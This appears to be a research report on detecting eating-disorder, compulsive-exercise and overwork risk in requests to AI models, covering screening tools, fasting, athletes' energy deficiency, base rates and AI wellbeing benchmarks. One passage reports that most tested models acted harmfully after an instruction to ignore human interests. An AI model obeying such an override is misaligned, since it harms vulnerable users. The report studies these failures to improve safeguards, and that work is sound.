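The Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire (EDE-Q) is longer, with 28 items about the previous 28 days. They cover attempts to restrict food and concerns about eating, body shape and weight. For example, respondents report on how many days they had a definite fear of gaining weight. Other items cover guilt after eating, eating in secret and discomfort at being seen eating, so the EDE-Q covers more of the signs in the table than the SCOFF does. Most answers run from 0 to 6, and their averages produce a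 global score.

No single pair of figures sums up the EDE-Q's accuracy, because the best threshold differs between populations:

- In a British sample of 559 people, Prnjak and colleagues found a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83% at a score of 2.8, but they relied on participants' own reports of whether they had an eating disorder.
- *Establishing General and Context‐Specific Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire (EDE‐Q) Cut‐Off Scores* (2026) compared Australian women who had diagnosed anorexia with women from the general population. At almost the same score, sensitivity was 91% and specificity 71%.
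- A Chinese validation study cited in *Screening-positive subclinical eating disorder symptoms and associated factors among high school students* used a threshold of only 1.27, with a sensitivity of 79.4% and a specificity of 88.2%.

These accuracy figures apply only to people who answered all five SCOFF questions, so an assistant that hasn't asked them can't rely on the figures. A user who writes that food dominates their life has answered only one. If a developer counted the other four as "no", most ill users would appear healthy. If a model guessed them from the user's tone, the result would be a new test with unknown accuracy.

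Even complete answers depend on honesty and insight. *The accuracy and suitability of eating disorder screening tools* (Kozmér, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a British study of women visiting their family doctor in which the SCOFF questionnaire missed two cases because the patients did not disclose their symptoms. Someone whose restriction is ego-syntonic, meaning that it fits their values and self-image, could also truthfully deny worrying about losing control, because they feel in control.

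An assistant could ask users the questionnaires' questions directly, but there is little evidence on whether that would help. Feltner and colleagues found no study that directly measured the benefits or harms of screening for eating disorders, and the USPSTF concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against screening people without signs or symptoms. For now, the questionnaires are more useful for showing an assistant which signs to notice than for scoring users.

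### Intermittent and prolonged fasting

Intermittent fasting means limiting food to certain hours of the day or certain days of the week. *Intermittent fasting* reports a survey of 2,762 Canadian adolescents and young adults, in which 47.7% of female participants and 38.4% of male participants had fasted this way in the previous 12 months. Those who fasted reported more disordered eating, and the link was most consistent among women.

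The article then describes a substantial risk of developing disordered eating "due to engaging in intermittent fasting." The survey can't show this, because it measured fasting and symptoms at the same time. *The impact of intermittent energy restriction on women's health* discusses the same data and says it is more likely that people with eating disorder traits are drawn to fasting. Studies of what happens after a fast don't settle the question either. *Ramadan and the Iftar Meal* cites research linking fasting to later eating disorders, particularly bulimia, while *Examining Associations Between Fasting Behavior, Orthorexia Nervosa, and Eating Disorders* cites a study that found no significant rise in disordered eating after a fast.

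An assistant can take the association between fasting and symptoms of disordered eating into account without knowing which causes the other. People who ask about fasting are probably somewhat more likely than other dieters to have these symptoms. But *Ramadan and the Iftar Meal* goes too far in calling intermittent fasting a key disordered eating behaviour. Taken literally, that description would put nearly half of the young women in the Canadian survey in the risky group, and an assistant could learn almost nothing about any one of them from the label.

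A user's reason for fasting can be a warning sign. Someone who asks whether milk in coffee breaks a fast is probably just checking the rules. Someone who has already drunk the coffee and asks whether they have to start again from zero sounds more like they are fasting to make up for eating. So does someone who wants to fast because of what they ate last night. *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction*, a 2026 review, advises people with an eating disorder, or with significant symptoms of one, to avoid fasting in general.

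Multi-day fasts call for caution even without such signs. They can disturb the balance of salts in the blood, and eating again too quickly afterwards can also be dangerous. *Psychological and Psychiatric Consequences of Prolonged Fasting* reports that people with anorexia often use extended fasts as compulsive rituals, and that wellness culture may hide the early signs by promoting fasting. It also describes a patient with anorexia who repeatedly had paranoid and hallucinatory episodes right after week-long fasts, though such reactions are uncommon. It recommends checking for dietary rigidity, concern about body image and obsessive-compulsive traits before a fast, and postponing the fast if they appear.

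### Religious fasting

During Ramadan, Muslims go without food and drink from dawn to sunset for 29 or 30 days. A month of daily fasting without water would look severe in any other setting, but here it is a shared obligation. Most people who ask how to keep up their energy during Ramadan are fasting along with their whole community, with a meal before dawn and another at sunset.

*Adapting CBT-E for the Middle East*, a paper on a form of cognitive behavioural therapy for eating disorders, argues that these illnesses can be life-threatening and so fall within the Qur'an's exemption from fasting for people who are ill. It adds that major clinical guidelines advise people with eating disorders not to fast. Fasting sets off symptoms and also blocks the treatment, which begins by establishing three meals and two or three planned snacks spread through the day. Other traditions make similar exceptions,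 such as Jewish law, which requires a person to eat on Yom Kippur if fasting would endanger their life.

Refusing a religious exemption from fasting is a weaker sign of disordered eating than it appears. People who can't fast may feel ashamed or left out, according to *Adapting CBT-E for the Middle East*. *Ramadan Fasting and NCDs* describes an intense desire to fast even among people whose religion excuses them, and notes that many people with diabetes fast despite the risk of complications. Most of them presumably want to belong or to fulfil a duty. It is more worrying if the person talks mainly about weight, is relieved to have an accepted reason not to eat, skips the sunset meal or wants to keep fasting after the month ends.

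Fasting with diabetes can be dangerous whatever the motive. Insulin and some diabetes tablets can push blood sugar dangerously low when a person doesn't eat. Doctors generally advise a visit well before Ramadan, so they can judge the risk and adjust medicines, and they advise some patients not to fast at all. Those who do fast should check their blood sugar during the day and break the fast if it goes too low or too high. A mention of diabetes in a question about Ramadan is therefore medically important, even if nothing in the message suggests an eating disorder.

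### Supervised weight loss and appetite-reducing drugs

Medical treatment can produce several of the same signs. A patient preparing for weight-loss surgery may have to follow a very restrictive diet with strict rules and regular weighing. Someone who takes semaglutide or tirzepatide, prescription drugs that reduce appetite, may lose weight quickly, feel full after a few bites and have nausea. In these patients, severe restriction, rapid weight loss, strict rules and some physical symptoms are therefore weaker evidence of an eating disorder, though severe symptoms still need medical attention. Guilt, attempts to compensate for eating, and secrecy are stronger evidence because no treatment plan requires them.

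Supervision doesn't rule out an eating disorder either. *Identifying Eating Disorders in Adolescents and Adults Living With Higher Weight* (House, McMaster and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 14% of people who seek treatment for obesity have binge eating disorder and 1% have bulimia. The paper adds that restrictive disorders may be undercounted in heavier people because clinicians often don't expect them. The first clinical guidelines on eating disorders in people with higher weight recommend that health services screen everyone who seeks help with weight loss, starting with a brief questionnaire, followed by the EDE-Q and an interview where necessary.

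The questionnaires are less dependable for people with higher weight. House and colleagues found that the EDE-Q's sensitivity in this group ranged from 16% to 88% across seven studies. Part of the problem may be that patients who report limiting their food score higher on the EDE-Q, even if they are following medical advice.

It helps an assistant to compare the request with the purpose of the treatment. A user who says they are rarely hungry on their medication and asks how to get enough protein is trying to stay well. Another user might describe the same loss of appetite but ask how to use it to skip more meals, or say their clinic wants them to eat more but they would rather not. The second user is using the treatment to cut back on food more than was intended.

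Ashley Moskovich, a psychologist Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, was particularly concerned about people who look for substances with effects similar to these drugs. A person who buys such a product without a prescription may only want to save money, but they may have no clinician to check whether the dose is safe, whether they are eating enough, or whether they should be losing weight at all.

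## Warning signs in requests about training and work

In both training and work, the more useful warning signs are how the person reacts to a break and whether they carry on once they are hurt or ill. Strict rules and physical discomfort are weak signs in an athlete, as they are in someone on a supervised diet, because a good marathon plan sets out every session for months and leaves the runner tired. Long working hours are also a weak sign, because some people have no choice about them.

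### How researchers measure compulsive exercise

In *Exercise addiction* (2026), Chhabra, Demetrovics and colleagues list a dozen names for exercise that a person can't control, and more than 30 questionnaires that measure it. They prefer "exercise addiction" to "compulsive exercise" because they think the problem involves dependence as well as compulsion. The Exercise Addiction Inventory, one of the most widely used questionnaires, has six statements, each rated from 1 to 5. The statements cover how much exercise dominates the person's life, whether they use it to change their mood, whether they need more of it over time, how they feel without it, whether it causes conflict, and whether they relapse after cutting down. A score of 24 out of 30 is a warning sign but isn't enough for a diagnosis.

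The Compulsive Exercise Test is more closely tied to eating disorders. It has 24 statements, each scored from 0 to 5, in five groups. Meyer, Plateau and colleagues (*The Compulsive Exercise Test*, 2016) gave it to 356 women with eating disorders and 360 without. The table shows the average scores.

| Part of the test | Example | Patients | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance and rules | Feeling extremely guilty after missing a session | 2.75 | 1.74 |
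| Weight control | Exercising more after eating too much | 3.47 | 2.59 |
| Lack of enjoyment | Finding exercise a chore | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Rigidity | Following a set routine | 2.90 | 2.37 |
| Mood improvement | Feeling happier after exercise | 3.37 | 3.26 |

Both groups felt better after exercise, so a user who says that running keeps them sane has revealed very little. Rigidity is also a weak warning sign, because it no longer helped to tell the groups apart once Meyer and colleagues took the other four parts into account.

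Training through injury and guilt about missed sessions are better signs, and both belong to the first part of the test. For example, a runner with a stress fracture might ask how to keep a daily streak going. Distress about rest days is a similar sign. Many keen athletes ask whether they can do something gentle on a day off, but someone who asks for a plan with no days off because resting makes them feel guilty may be unable to stop.

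Exercising to make up for eating is also a sign of disordered eating, but it is harder to judge. The women without eating disorders scored 2.59 out of 5 on weight control, so many of them must also exercise to manage their weight. A user who must finish a run before they are allowed dinner shows a clearer warning sign. Lack of enjoyment also needs context. People who dislike exercise usually skip it, so the concern is someone who hates every session and still can't miss one.

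These comparisons are better evidence about exercise within an eating disorder than about people whose only problem is exercise. The test's usual cut-off of 15 had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 73%, but only for separating patients who reported frequent driven exercise from patients who did not. There is no reason to expect the same accuracy among ordinary gym users.

High standards are a weak warning sign on their own. Bills, Muir and colleagues (2025), in *Perfectionism and compulsive exercise*, combined seven studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between striving for perfection and compulsive exercise. A trait coaches praise can therefore accompany a harmful habit, but it explains only about a tenth of the variation in compulsive exercise scores.

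### How common it is among athletes and gym users

Chhabra and colleagues cite a survey of 3,760 exercisers from 15 countries in which 9.5% were at risk of exercise addiction. They also cite estimates of 14% for endurance athletes, 8% for people in fitness activities and 6% for those in power sports. But *Prevalence and Correlates of Exercise Addiction* put the figure at 30.7% among health club users recruited through social media.

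Chhabra and colleagues think such figures are inflated, because a high score may reflect passion or commitment to a sport. They consider true exercise addiction rare. They also report that it is about 3.5 times as common among people with eating disorders as among others, so signs of both in one conversation deserve more weight than either alone.

### Training on too little food

Relative energy deficiency in sport, the damage that comes from training on too little food, starts with low energy availability. Energy availability is what remains for the rest of the body after exercise, and researchers calculate it as:

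energy availability = (energy eaten − energy used in exercise) ÷ fat-free body mass

When energy availability stays too low, the body saves energy by cutting back on functions such as reproduction and bone repair. Mountjoy, Ackerman and colleagues (2023), in *2023 International Olympic Committee's (IOC) consensus statement*, distinguish short, mild shortages, which do little harm, from prolonged or severe ones, which can damage health and performance. They advise against a single numerical threshold because people differ and the quantities are hard to measure outside a laboratory. An assistant that estimated energy availability from a user's food diary would therefore give a false sense of precision.

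In interview studies, mainly of endurance athletes below elite level, eating too little sometimes brought better performance or a coach's approval at first. Mountjoy and colleagues say in their consensus statement that these early rewards make it harder for athletes to recognise the longer-term danger.

Doctors can assess the condition with a three-step tool, which Stellingwerff, Mountjoy and colleagues (2023) describe in *Review of the scientific rationale, development and validation*. An athlete first completes a questionnaire or interview. If it suggests a risk, clinicians score a list of indicators and place the athlete in a green, yellow, orange or red band. A doctor then rules out other causes, makes the diagnosis and plans treatment.

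The scoring gives the most weight to the best-supported signs. Missing periods for 3 to 11 months counts as one primary indicator, and missing them for a year or more counts as two. A recent stress fracture in the pelvis counts as one. A runner asking for a faster training plan could mention in one sentence that she has had no periods for a year and recently had such a fracture. Together, these are the equivalent of three primary indicators. *Endocrine markers of energy deficiency and within-day energy balance metrics*, which uses a version of the tool adapted for research, classes that as moderate to high risk.

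She might not think either fact important. *Application of relative energy deficiency in sport (REDs) guidelines* (McGahan, Carroll and Molyneux, 2026) describes a study of dancers training for professional careers in which 18.8% thought it normal for female dancers not to have periods. Because the user may have no reason to hide lost periods, they are one of the more useful signs in a text request. However, pregnancy and hormonal disorders can also stop periods, some contraceptives hide the change, and men have no equally visible sign. Low sex drive is a possible sign in men, but few would mention it when asking for a cycling plan.

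Mountjoy and colleagues give estimates of how many athletes are affected that range from 23% to 79.5% for women and from 15% to 70% for men. These figures cover indicators of low energy availability as well as the syndrome itself, although BMJ Group's summary presents a similar range as the prevalence of the syndrome. Rates also differ greatly by type of sport. In *Impact of Relative Energy Deficiency in Sport (REDs) on Bone Health*, doctors had diagnosed the condition in 18 of 26 elite endurance athletes but only 2 of 56 strength athletes.

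Some researchers doubt that the syndrome exists in the form the Olympic committee describes. Jeukendrup, Areta and colleagues (2024) worry in *Does Relative Energy Deficiency in Sport (REDs) Syndrome Exist?* that practitioners increasingly diagnose it largely from symptoms. The dispute matters less for an assistant than for a clinic, because missing periods and repeated stress fractures need a doctor's attention whatever the diagnosis.

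### Overtraining and muscle breakdown

Overtraining syndrome is a long decline in performance, usually with fatigue and low mood, that ordinary rest doesn't fix. It is hard to distinguish from the effects of eating too little. Mountjoy and colleagues cite a review in which 18 of 21 studies of overtraining showed signs of low energy or carbohydrate availability, so some of the athletes may have been underfed rather than overtrained. A typical request might be, "I'm training harder than ever and getting slower. What should I add?" Adding more training could make either problem worse, even though the request sounds dedicated.

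Muscle breakdown after extreme effort, or exertional rhabdomyolysis, is more urgent. Damaged muscle releases its contents into the blood, which can injure the kidneys. This can happen after a first session of an intense new workout, especially in heat, even to someone without a compulsion to exercise or an eating disorder. The main signs are severe pain, swelling or weakness in the muscles, and dark, cola-coloured urine. Someone who describes these and asks how to get through tomorrow's session needs emergency care. Ordinary soreness after exercise is common and harmless, so stiff legs alone don't justify the same alarm.

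### Muscle dysmorphia

Muscle dysmorphia is a form of body dysmorphic disorder, an illness in which people fixate on flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. People with muscle dysmorphia are preoccupied with the belief that they are too small or not muscular enough, and they may train excessively, follow strict diets or use anabolic steroids. According to *The impact of peer and media pressure on muscle dysmorphia*, proposed criteria include continuing these habits despite knowing they cause harm.

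Ganson, Mitchison and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and correlates of muscle dysmorphia*, surveyed 1,488 boys and men aged 15 to 35 in Canada and the United States and found that 2.8% probably had muscle dysmorphia. In an earlier Canadian study, 26% of boys and men scored above the cut-off on a symptom questionnaire. The samples differed, and Ganson and colleagues also required distress or impaired functioning and excluded people with an eating disorder.

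Wanting more muscle is therefore a very weak sign. A user who asks how to gain muscle over the winter is probably an ordinary gym-goer. There is much more reason to worry about a user who says that he is bigger than all his friends but still feels tiny, and that he has stopped seeing them so that he never misses a session. A safeguard built around weight loss could miss him, because he wants to gain weight and may be asking how to eat more.

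### Long hours, stroke and heart disease

The best-known estimate of the harm from overwork comes from the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. In *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*, Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues (2021) estimated that 488 million people worked 55 hours or more a week in 2016. They attributed 745,194 deaths to those hours, or 4.9% of all deaths from stroke and ischaemic heart disease (disease caused by poor blood supply to the heart).

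Nobody counted these deaths directly. The researchers first combined studies that compared people working long hours with people working 35 to 40 hours. Working at least 55 hours was associated with a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease. They then used 2,324 surveys from 154 countries to estimate how many people worked such hours. If a share *p* of a population does so and their risk is *R* times as high, the fraction of cases due to long hours is:

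*p*(*R* − 1) ÷ [1 + *p*(*R* − 1)]

If 10% of people work long hours and *R* = 1.35, the result is about 3.4%. The estimate came from multiplying the total number of deaths by fractions like this one.

The calculation's weakest step may be its estimate for stroke. Pega and colleagues judged the evidence that long hours increase deaths from stroke inadequate, so they used the figure for non-fatal strokes instead. The calculation also assumes that long hours cause the extra disease. In *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* (2024), Rugulies, who also co-wrote the WHO and ILO estimates, describes critics' concern that other differences between workers, such as health habits, could explain part of the link with heart disease. The critics also presented data suggesting that the harm may be limited to workers of low socioeconomic position.

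A large Danish study found no clear rise in heart disease overall among people working more than 48 hours a week, but a 27% higher risk among workers of low socioeconomic position. Danish and French studies linked long hours to strokes caused by bleeding, but the Danish research found no link to strokes overall, and the French research found none to strokes caused by blocked blood vessels. The Danish heart study is an imperfect test of Pega and colleagues' estimate because it included people working 49 to 54 hours, for whom they had also found no clear increase in heart disease.

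The link between stroke and working 55 or more hours a week seems credible, but the exact number of deaths is much less certain. Stroke is uncommon, and a user who mentions working 60 hours a week has only a modestly higher risk of it, so an assistant needs other signs before treating the request as dangerous.

### Work addiction and hours that someone is forced to work

The Bergen Work Addiction Scale, a common questionnaire, asks how often in the past year a person has:

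- thought about how to free up more time for work
- worked much longer than they intended
- worked to reduce guilt, anxiety, helplessness or depression
- ignored other people's advice to work less
- become stressed when prevented from working
- neglected hobbies, leisure or exercise because of work
- worked so much that their health suffered

Answering "often" or "always" to at least four items suggests work addiction. But a delivery driver with two jobs and rent to pay could reach four without wanting to work so much. He works longer than he intended, can't follow his wife's advice to cut down, has given up football and is becoming ill. The items about working to relieve guilt and becoming stressed when unable to work better distinguish addiction from financial need, though the driver may also be stressed about lost pay.

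The "996" schedule, which became common in China's technology industry, shows how praise can hide this difference. Employees work from 9am to 9pm, six days a week, for a total of 72 hours, or 60 after two hours of daily breaks. In 2019 Jack Ma, co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, called the chance to work such hours a blessing, while programmers protested online that the schedule would put them in intensive care. China's highest court declared the schedule illegal in 2021.

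A request to "help me stick to a 996 routine" could come from a founder who feels worthless on Sundays or from an employee who expects to lose their job if they leave at six. Both may sound equally ambitious, because employees also learn to present long hours as commitment, but only the founder shows a sign of compulsion.

### Sleep loss and stimulants

How much someone sleeps is often a better guide to immediate danger from work than how many hours they work. Most adults need at least seven hours of sleep a night, and in laboratory tests people who have been awake for about 17 hours can perform as badly as people who have had a few drinks. Asking how to recover from one late night before a deadline is ordinary. It is more worrying if the person has slept very little for weeks, plans to cut sleep further, or intends to drive home after working through the night.

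Stimulants can hide sleepiness without replacing sleep. Coffee is rarely a warning sign, and a person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may have a good reason to ask about their prescribed medicine. Taking someone else's tablets or more than the prescribed dose to keep working is a stronger sign. These drugs can raise heart rate and blood pressure, so a user who has chest pain and asks whether they can take another dose needs urgent medical help. They can also suppress appetite, so a request about working longer may also involve restricted eating.

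### Which signs carry over from eating disorders

The evidence for the training column below comes partly from the questionnaires. The work column is mostly reasoning by analogy.

| Sign | In training | In work |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on despite symptoms | Strong, whether the cause is compulsion or a coach | Strong, whether the cause is compulsion or a manager |
| Guilt or anxiety during a break | Strong | Useful for people who feel driven, but absent in many who have no choice |
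| Making up for a lapse | Fairly strong if a missed session or a meal leads to extra exercise | Weak, since catching up may just mean meeting a deadline |
| Secrecy | Useful if the person hides an injury from a doctor or coach | Useful if they hide stimulant use, but weak if they only hide tiredness from an employer |
| Rigid rules | Weak, because good training plans are strict | Weak, because employers often set the schedule |
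| Goals that keep moving | Weak unless success brings no relief | Weak unless success brings no relief |
| Rapid weight loss | Important, but absent in much muscle dysmorphia | Not a sign of overwork in itself |

### What AI tests cover

Most tests of AI training advice measure the quality of the plan. *Keepace.ai* (2026) describes a Chinese-language fitness model and an expert-designed scoring guide that covers exercise safety, scientific accuracy, coaching and how well advice fits the user. A plan can score well on all of these, based on what the user has said about themselves, and still feed a compulsion they haven't mentioned.

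Other measures are less relevant to detecting this harm. According to *A Survey of Large Models in Sports* (2026), researchers commonly score training plans with BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text. A plan that schedules daily runs for an injured runner could still score well. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) examines how much three models' exercise plans vary when researchers repeat a request, but a model can make the same mistake about the user every time.

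Wellbeing tests measure more directly how an assistant treats people. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that HumaneBench gave 15 models 800 prompts on issues such as body image, unhealthy attachment and relationship stress. According to ForkLog, the models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% began to act harmfully after an instruction to ignore human interests. This is relevant to a fitness or productivity app whose system prompt tells the model to accept no excuses, although that instruction is much milder than the one tested. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents a multi-turn test of harmful and supportive behaviour, motivated by harms such as deskilling and over-reliance on AI.

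The company Mpathic has a test for eating disorders that includes indirect cues framed as discipline or fitness, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). It is the closest test to one for dangerous training, but its results can't show how models handle compulsive exercise in people without disordered eating.

None of these tests isolates a dangerous request about training or work. That would require pairs of conversations in which two users ask for the same thing, such as a training plan with no rest days, but only one mentions a stress fracture or panic at the thought of stopping. A model would pass only if it detected the warning sign and still helped the other user train. The pairs about work would also need to include people who want to stop but can't, since a model trained to look for compulsion might miss them.

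## Base rates, the costs of error and where to set the threshold

Whatever signs an assistant relies on, it will sometimes suspect a person who is only training for a marathon and sometimes miss a person who is ill. How often it makes each mistake depends on how well it reads the signs and how common the risk is among the people who ask. When the risk is rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

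### How often a flag is right

Suppose an assistant receives one million requests for help with a diet, and 2% of them (20,000) come from people at risk. A detector that checks every request flags 90% of those 20,000 (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the rest unflagged (its specificity).

The detector flags 18,000 of the 20,000 risky requests and misses the other 2,000. It also wrongly flags 49,000 of the 980,000 harmless requests, or 5%. Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flagged requests are risky, so the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is 27%.

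The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a risk once a flag has appeared:

P(risk | flag) = P(flag | risk) × P(risk) ÷ P(flag)

A flag can come from a risky request or a harmless one, so P(flag) is the sum of those two possibilities. If *b* is the base rate, the share of requests in which the risk is present, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) ÷ [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

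The same calculation is quicker with odds. The detector flags 90% of risky requests and 5% of harmless ones, so a flag is 18 times as common among risky requests, which makes its likelihood ratio 18. Before the flag, the odds of risk are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 49, a probability of about 27%.

With the same detector, only 8% of flags would be right at a base rate of 0.5%, compared with 67% at a base rate of 10%. More than half would be right once the base rate passed about 5%.

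If the base rate stays at 2%, reducing false alarms would increase the share of flags that are correct more than catching the last few risky cases would. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share from 27% to 29%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% would bring it to 65%. If a detector were only as accurate as the SCOFF questionnaire is in adults, about 8% of its flags would be correct.

### How common eating disorders are

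The 2% in the example is close to published figures for the general population. *An integrative model as a step toward increasing the awareness* reports that between 0.7% and 2.2% of people have an eating disorder in a given year, and between 2.2% and 8.4% have one at some point in their lives. The lifetime range seems to reflect a difference between the sexes, because *The social media diet* gives averages of 2.2% for men and 8.4% for women.

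*The social media diet* also cites a global prevalence estimate of 0.7%, which combines 13.9 million people with anorexia or bulimia and 41.9 million with binge eating disorder or another specified eating disorder. A detector that recognised only anorexia and bulimia would miss about three quarters of these people.

Recorded diagnoses of eating disorders are much rarer than the cases researchers find in surveys. *Temporal Trends in the Epidemiology of Eating Disorders Between 2000 and 2022* reports that 0.05% of people aged 10 and over in the Danish registers for 2022 had anorexia, 0.02% had bulimia and 0.04% had another eating disorder. The rate was highest among girls and young women aged 15 to 19, at 0.76%.

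Young people have higher rates in surveys too, but the exact rate is uncertain. *The global prevalence of eating disorders in children and young people* (Faria, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) combined nine community studies and estimated that 5.23% of people up to the age of 24 have an eating disorder at any one time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41% to 10.05% because the studies' results ranged from 0.25% to 22.2%. Differences in location and in the diagnostic interview or questionnaire used explained much of this variation. In one English survey, the rate among 17- to 19-year-olds was 0.8% in 2017 and 12.5% in a later round.

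For an assistant, the rate among people who are about to diet is more relevant than the rate among everyone. Pehlivan, Okada and colleagues screened 727 people aged 16 to 25 who were starting or planning a diet of their own (*Eating disorder risk among Australian youth starting a diet in the community*, 2024). They found that 36.9% were at risk of a current eating disorder and 10% scored above the clinical cut-off. Nearly a quarter reported symptoms that matched a diagnosis they had never received. The participants were young and had signed up for a study of dieting, so the figures may be too high for a 50-year-old who asks for low-salt recipes.

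The table applies the detector from the example to each of these base rates. Faria and colleagues also cite the 22.4% figure for disordered eating, which comes from an earlier meta-analysis.

| Group | What researchers counted | Base rate | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish residents aged 10 and over | Recorded eating disorders | About 0.1% | 2% |
| General population | Eating disorders within 12 months | 0.7% to 2.2% | 11% to 29% |
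| People aged up to 24 | Current eating disorders | 5.2% | 50% |
| Young Australians starting a diet | Scores above a clinical cut-off | 10% | 67% |
| Children and young people | Disordered eating | 22.4% | 84% |
| Young Australians starting a diet | Any risk on a screening questionnaire | 36.9% | 91% |

The last column unrealistically assumes that the detector is equally accurate for every group and every definition of risk. Even so, much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted as a case. A student who feels guilty after every meal but doesn't meet the criteria for a diagnosis would be a false alarm in the third row and a correct flag in the fifth. A developer therefore has to decide which people the detector should find before anyone can measure its error rate.

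The InsideOut Institute, an Australian research centre for eating disorders, followed about 500 young people who had shown no sign of risk when they began to diet. In results for a 2026 conference, nearly a third developed clinically significant risk within a month, and they had looked no different from the others beforehand. If this is right, some of the people an assistant helps with a diet will later become ill, even though their first message gave no sign that the assistant could have noticed.

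The finding needs a comparison with similar young people who did not diet. The researchers selected participants for their low scores, and some unusually low scores rise by chance on a retest. Starting a diet could also raise a score automatically if the questionnaire asks about attempts to limit food, as the EDE-Q does.

### Why extreme requests carry a higher base rate

People who ask for a very restrictive diet may be at higher risk of an eating disorder than people who ask about diets in general. In *Risk Behavior for Bulimia Among Adolescents*, only 7.6% of the adolescents followed a strict diet, but 72.3% of those who did showed behaviour that put them at risk of bulimia. The 72.3% figure may be partly circular, since questionnaires about eating disorders often count strict dieting as a symptom. It also covers only adolescents who followed a strict diet, and people who ask for one may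 not follow it.

Bayes' rule explains why the rate rises. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the diet requests from people at risk ask for something extreme, compared with 1% of those from everyone else. Of the million requests in the example, 6,000 extreme ones would come from people at risk and 9,800 from others. The base rate among extreme requests would be 38%, compared with 2% among all requests, even though most requests from people at risk were ordinary.

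Applying the detector's likelihood ratio of 18 to this 38% would then be a mistake. The result would be that 92% of flags are right, but the detector probably flagged many of these requests because they were extreme, so the calculation would count the same evidence twice. Within the extreme group, such a detector would flag nearly everyone, so its specificity would be far below 95%. A second sign, such as guilt after eating, is more useful if it provides information that the first did not.

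The base rate also depends on how often at-risk people ask. Someone preoccupied with food might well ask about diets more often than other dieters. If 1% of dieters are at risk and each sends three times as many requests as the others, about 3% of diet requests come from them.

### Developers' published rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gave no figure for eating disorders. Platformer converted the percentages into about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

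These estimates depend on detecting the conversations, so they include some false alarms and miss some real cases. OpenAI cautions that because the events are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can significantly change the result. In a footnote, it compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

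With a base rate of 0.07%, about 1% of the flags from the example's detector would be right. For half of them to be right, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.94%, or about six false flags per 10,000 harmless users.

A developer that ran an eating disorder detector on every conversation would face a similar problem. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that only about 6% of the million conversations Anthropic reviewed sought personal guidance, and that health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations it studied. Guidance about health therefore made up roughly 1.6% of all conversations. If 2% of those came from people at risk, they would account for about 0.03% of all traffic, and more than 99% of the detector's flags would be false.

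Checking only conversations about food, weight and exercise would avoid most of these false alarms. But it would miss people who reveal the problem while asking about something else, such as a student who mentions in a question about exams that she has stopped eating lunch to keep her mind clear.

### Why test scores don't predict false alarms

A developer might test the example's detector on 500 risky prompts and 500 harmless ones. It would flag 450 of the risky prompts and 25 of the harmless ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. On real diet requests with a base rate of 2%, only 27% of the same detector's flags would be right, because the test contained 25 times as large a share of risky prompts as real use.

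If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of risky and harmless examples, a score of 90% likely to be risky corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If 2% of the messages it sees in use are risky, a message with that score has only about a 16% chance of being risky. A developer who doesn't correct for the base rate will act on far too many harmless requests.

The choice of prompts matters as well as their number. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health were built around cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally, and that the error rates do not represent average use. Such cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but they exaggerate how often a model fails with ordinary users. A test can also be too easy. If the harmless prompts are requests for banana bread recipes and the risky ones openly mention starvation,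 a detector can score well without learning to tell which of two people asking for a stricter diet is at risk.

Anthropic tested older Claude models on three groups of messages about suicide and self-harm: clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous. The models responded appropriately to nearly all the clearly concerning messages and rarely refused the benign ones. Most socially endorsed requests that carry a risk would belong in the ambiguous group, so high scores on the other two groups are weak evidence of how well a model would notice that risk.

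Many tests report a harmless rate, the share of risky test prompts for which the model's answer did not assist or reinforce the harm. Like sensitivity, it is calculated from risky cases, but it measures the answer, and a model can give a harmless answer without noticing the risk. Suppose a model recognises the risk in 60 of 100 risky prompts and answers 55 of those safely. It misses the risk in the other 40, but 25 of them happen to receive a moderate plan that does no harm. The model's harmless rate is 80%, while its sensitivity is 60%.

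A model may also notice a problem and still make it worse, as in the "disclaimer-compliance" that Pucci and colleagues found. A harmless rate also doesn't measure how a model handles safe requests. A model that refused every question about food would have a perfect harmless rate but be useless to anyone with heart disease. Putting a harmless rate into the formula for positive predictive value therefore gives a meaningless result.

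### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm does little harm if the assistant only adds a line about eating enough. Refusing a harmless request does more harm, because the user loses the help. Someone with high blood pressure may give up on changing their diet, or follow a diet that a friend recommends.

Trials of weight-loss programmes suggest that this lost help can be valuable, even for some people with eating disorders. *The impact of weight loss interventions on disordered eating symptoms* (Tsompanaki, Koutoukidis and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 trials, which included 3,364 adults with overweight or obesity. Disordered eating scores improved by 1.47 standard deviations between the start and end of the programmes, and people who began with an eating disorder improved most.

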